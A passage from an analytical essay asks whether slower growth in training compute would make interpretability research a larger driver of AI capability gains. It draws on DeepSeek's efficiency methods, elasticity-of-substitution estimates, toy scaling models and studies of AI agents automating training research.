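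DeepSeek still had to make this design run efficiently on its hardware. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many processors and constantly sends activations between them, which is a particular problem when the connections are slow. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves data while the processors are calculating, so the processors spend less time waiting. This systems engineering requires no knowledge of what the network has learned.

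Other parts of the design owe more to what happens inside a network:

- DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and gave each small block of values its own scale, which limits the damage from outliers.
- To stop a few experts from getting most of the work, the training program counts the tokens each expert receives and adjusts its chance of being chosen.
- Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values. This works only if they contain a lot of redundancy, which researchers could discover either by examining activations or by training a compressed model and checking its score.

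The first two use simple statistics of the kind that helped researchers before 2015. Sanderson and colleagues credit the saving to latent attention, mixture of experts and low-precision training together, without measuring what each contributed. But the reduction in active weights could explain almost all of it, so knowledge of internals probably made a smaller contribution. None of these methods required anyone to reverse-engineer a learned mechanism.

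Other Chinese developers also worked on efficiency, including Alibaba with its attention gate and Xiaomi with its learned sink, but their work doesn't show that scarce chips lead developers to rely more on interpretability.

The natural experiment is only partial, because Chinese developers could draw on research by people with more compute. Barnett lists 17 innovations used in pre-training DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed only five. He suspects that even this count overstates its contribution, since companies tend to cite their own work. If compute stopped growing everywhere, no developer could borrow methods that others had tested on larger machines. The restrictions also only partly limited Chinese companies' access to compute. According to LaC News24, American rules prohibit selling them the most advanced chips but don't stop them from using such chips remotely.

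### Gains that depend on growing compute

Slower growth in compute could also make methods improve more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of what people measure as algorithmic progress has come from using a few inventions at ever larger scales. If so, limits on compute would reduce these gains too, and understanding could become less productive just when developers needed it most.

A toy model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a method's compute-equivalent gain G depends on training compute C as

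G = k × C^γ

where k is a constant. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This requires 4.1^γ = 1.63, so γ is ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1, or about 0.35. The exponents from their scaling experiments imply similar values of γ, about 0.39 for the modern transformer and 0.33 for the retro one.

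| Annual growth in training compute | Annual growth in the gain |
|---|---|
| 4.1-fold, the trend for notable models | 63% |
| 3.3-fold, the growth of world AI computing capacity | 51% |
| 2.4-fold, the rough estimate from current spending | 35% |
| 1.5-fold | 15% |
| None | 0% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Compute here means the total used to train a notable model, not a company's spending or its budget for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues note that compute for the best models grew faster than 4.1-fold a year, and fitting that trend would give a different γ.

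The choice of baseline matters even more. When the baseline is an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same mixture-of-experts models have a twofold advantage that doesn't grow with compute. A developer who already uses transformers would therefore notice no slowdown of this kind. The model describes how the benefit of one past invention changes as compute grows, and it can't predict how often researchers will invent something new.

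Gundlach and colleagues also think that limited compute would make new methods harder to discover. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and researchers who can't run a large one may abandon it. Understanding could help if it let them predict which methods would improve at scale. Wortsman and colleagues used small models to predict a training failure in a larger one, but that is probably easier than predicting that an unproven design will outperform the standard one at scale.

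Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises as well, because the algorithms are already good enough to make full use of the available compute. In this case, even a perfect understanding of networks would not raise capability without more hardware.

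But they also give a reason to doubt that the world is like this. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because compute was growing and companies wanted them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as those at universities already do to some extent. The exponents measured so far would then be a poor guide to what researchers would discover.

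Slow growth would also change which kinds of understanding are valuable. Residual connections and query-key normalisation removed obstacles that appeared when developers made networks deeper or larger. If networks stopped growing, developers would meet fewer such obstacles, and removing them would be worth less. Savings that don't depend on a larger training run, such as storing a finished model in fewer bits, would keep their value.

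### Can more thought replace experiments?

If compute for experiments became scarce, developers might compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for research compute and human labour in AI companies. With equal weights on the two inputs, their formula for effective research effort is

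F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute and L is labour. Above σ = 1 the inputs are substitutes, so a team can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the whole project. At σ = 0, effort equals the smaller of K and L.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they used raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

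The estimates differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation as its price fell, which is how buyers behave when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If researchers need such experiments, companies spent more on an input as its price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

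The difference matters a great deal if compute is scarce. Suppose a company starts with K = L = 1 and loses 90% of its research compute. It keeps about 46% of its research effort if σ = 2.58, but only 10% if σ = 0, however good its researchers are.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs, which implies a very different ratio. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly assign different amounts of labour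 and compute to research teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

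These figures suggest that scarce compute wouldn't stop people from inventing important methods. But they cover only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at scale. Barnett also found that the compute used for innovations that needed more than negligible calculation had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. He adds that researchers short of compute would probably stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for different kinds of innovation, so a cap might block fewer discoveries than his count implies.

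However, a tool that lets researchers learn twice as much from each experiment works more like a doubling of research compute than like extra labour. If the company in the example had lost 90% of its compute, such a tool would raise its research effort by 100% with σ = 0, but by only about 17% with σ = 2.58. Interpretability tools of this kind would therefore be most valuable if thought can't replace experiments, while general insight that lets researchers do without experiments would be more valuable if it can.

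### Choosing which ideas to test

Some tools reduce the number of experiments researchers need to run, for example the recall tests derived from induction heads. If compute and data grow more slowly, such tools may become more useful, depending on whether researchers are short of ideas or compute.

Suppose that one idea in a hundred works, and that a test based on understanding takes little compute and passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Of 100 ideas, it passes 0.8 good ones and 19.8 bad ones on average, so about 3.9% of those that pass are good. The table shows how many good ideas a laboratory would find on average.

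| Ideas available | Full experiments affordable | Good ideas found without the test | Good ideas found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

If ideas are unlimited, the test multiplies the number of discoveries from search by about four, whether compute is plentiful or scarce. It therefore adds fewer discoveries when compute is scarce (0.7, compared with 2.9 when compute is plentiful). If the laboratory has only 100 ideas, the test adds more when compute is scarce. With plenty of compute, the laboratory can try every idea and hardly needs the test, but with 25 experiments the test adds about half a discovery.

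AI agents could push research towards the first case, because they can propose and code variants far faster than people. Whitfill and Wu mention one system that has already found improvements, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with faster inference, and less with new architectures, which take more to test. Agents would favour empirical search wherever experiments need few resources, even if large training runs became scarce.

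So far, AI agents searching for ways to improve training seem to run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept making progress, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The comparison is rough because the agents' results come from a single run and the human costs come from interviews.

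The plateau leaves room for other ways of finding improvements, but the people who did better than the agents weren't necessarily studying learned mechanisms. Agents may also become better at choosing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's own assessment that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. If agents can judge ideas well without examining a network's internals, they could replace interpretability as a way to reduce the number of experiments needed.

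### A larger share of slower progress

If growth in compute slowed, interpretability could account for a larger share of AI progress without contributing more than before. Suppose interpretability makes training 10% more efficient each year, and the only other source of progress is growing compute. On a logarithmic scale, interpretability then supplies about 6% of annual progress when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and about 19% when it grows 1.5-fold.

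Interpretability research's share of progress could rise even if its contribution fell. If scarce compute also made the research harder, so that it improved efficiency by only 5% a year, its share would still be about 11%. Someone looking only at shares might conclude that the research had become more productive, when it had only slowed less than everything else.

The worry about spillover, however, is mainly that capabilities will arrive sooner. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a 10% efficiency gain brings a given capability forward by about 25 days. With compute growing 1.5-fold a year, the same gain brings it forward by about 86 days, and even a 5% gain brings it forward by about 44. So in a slowdown, a finding could hasten a dangerous capability by more than it would today, although the capability would probably still arrive later than if compute had kept growing at today's rate.
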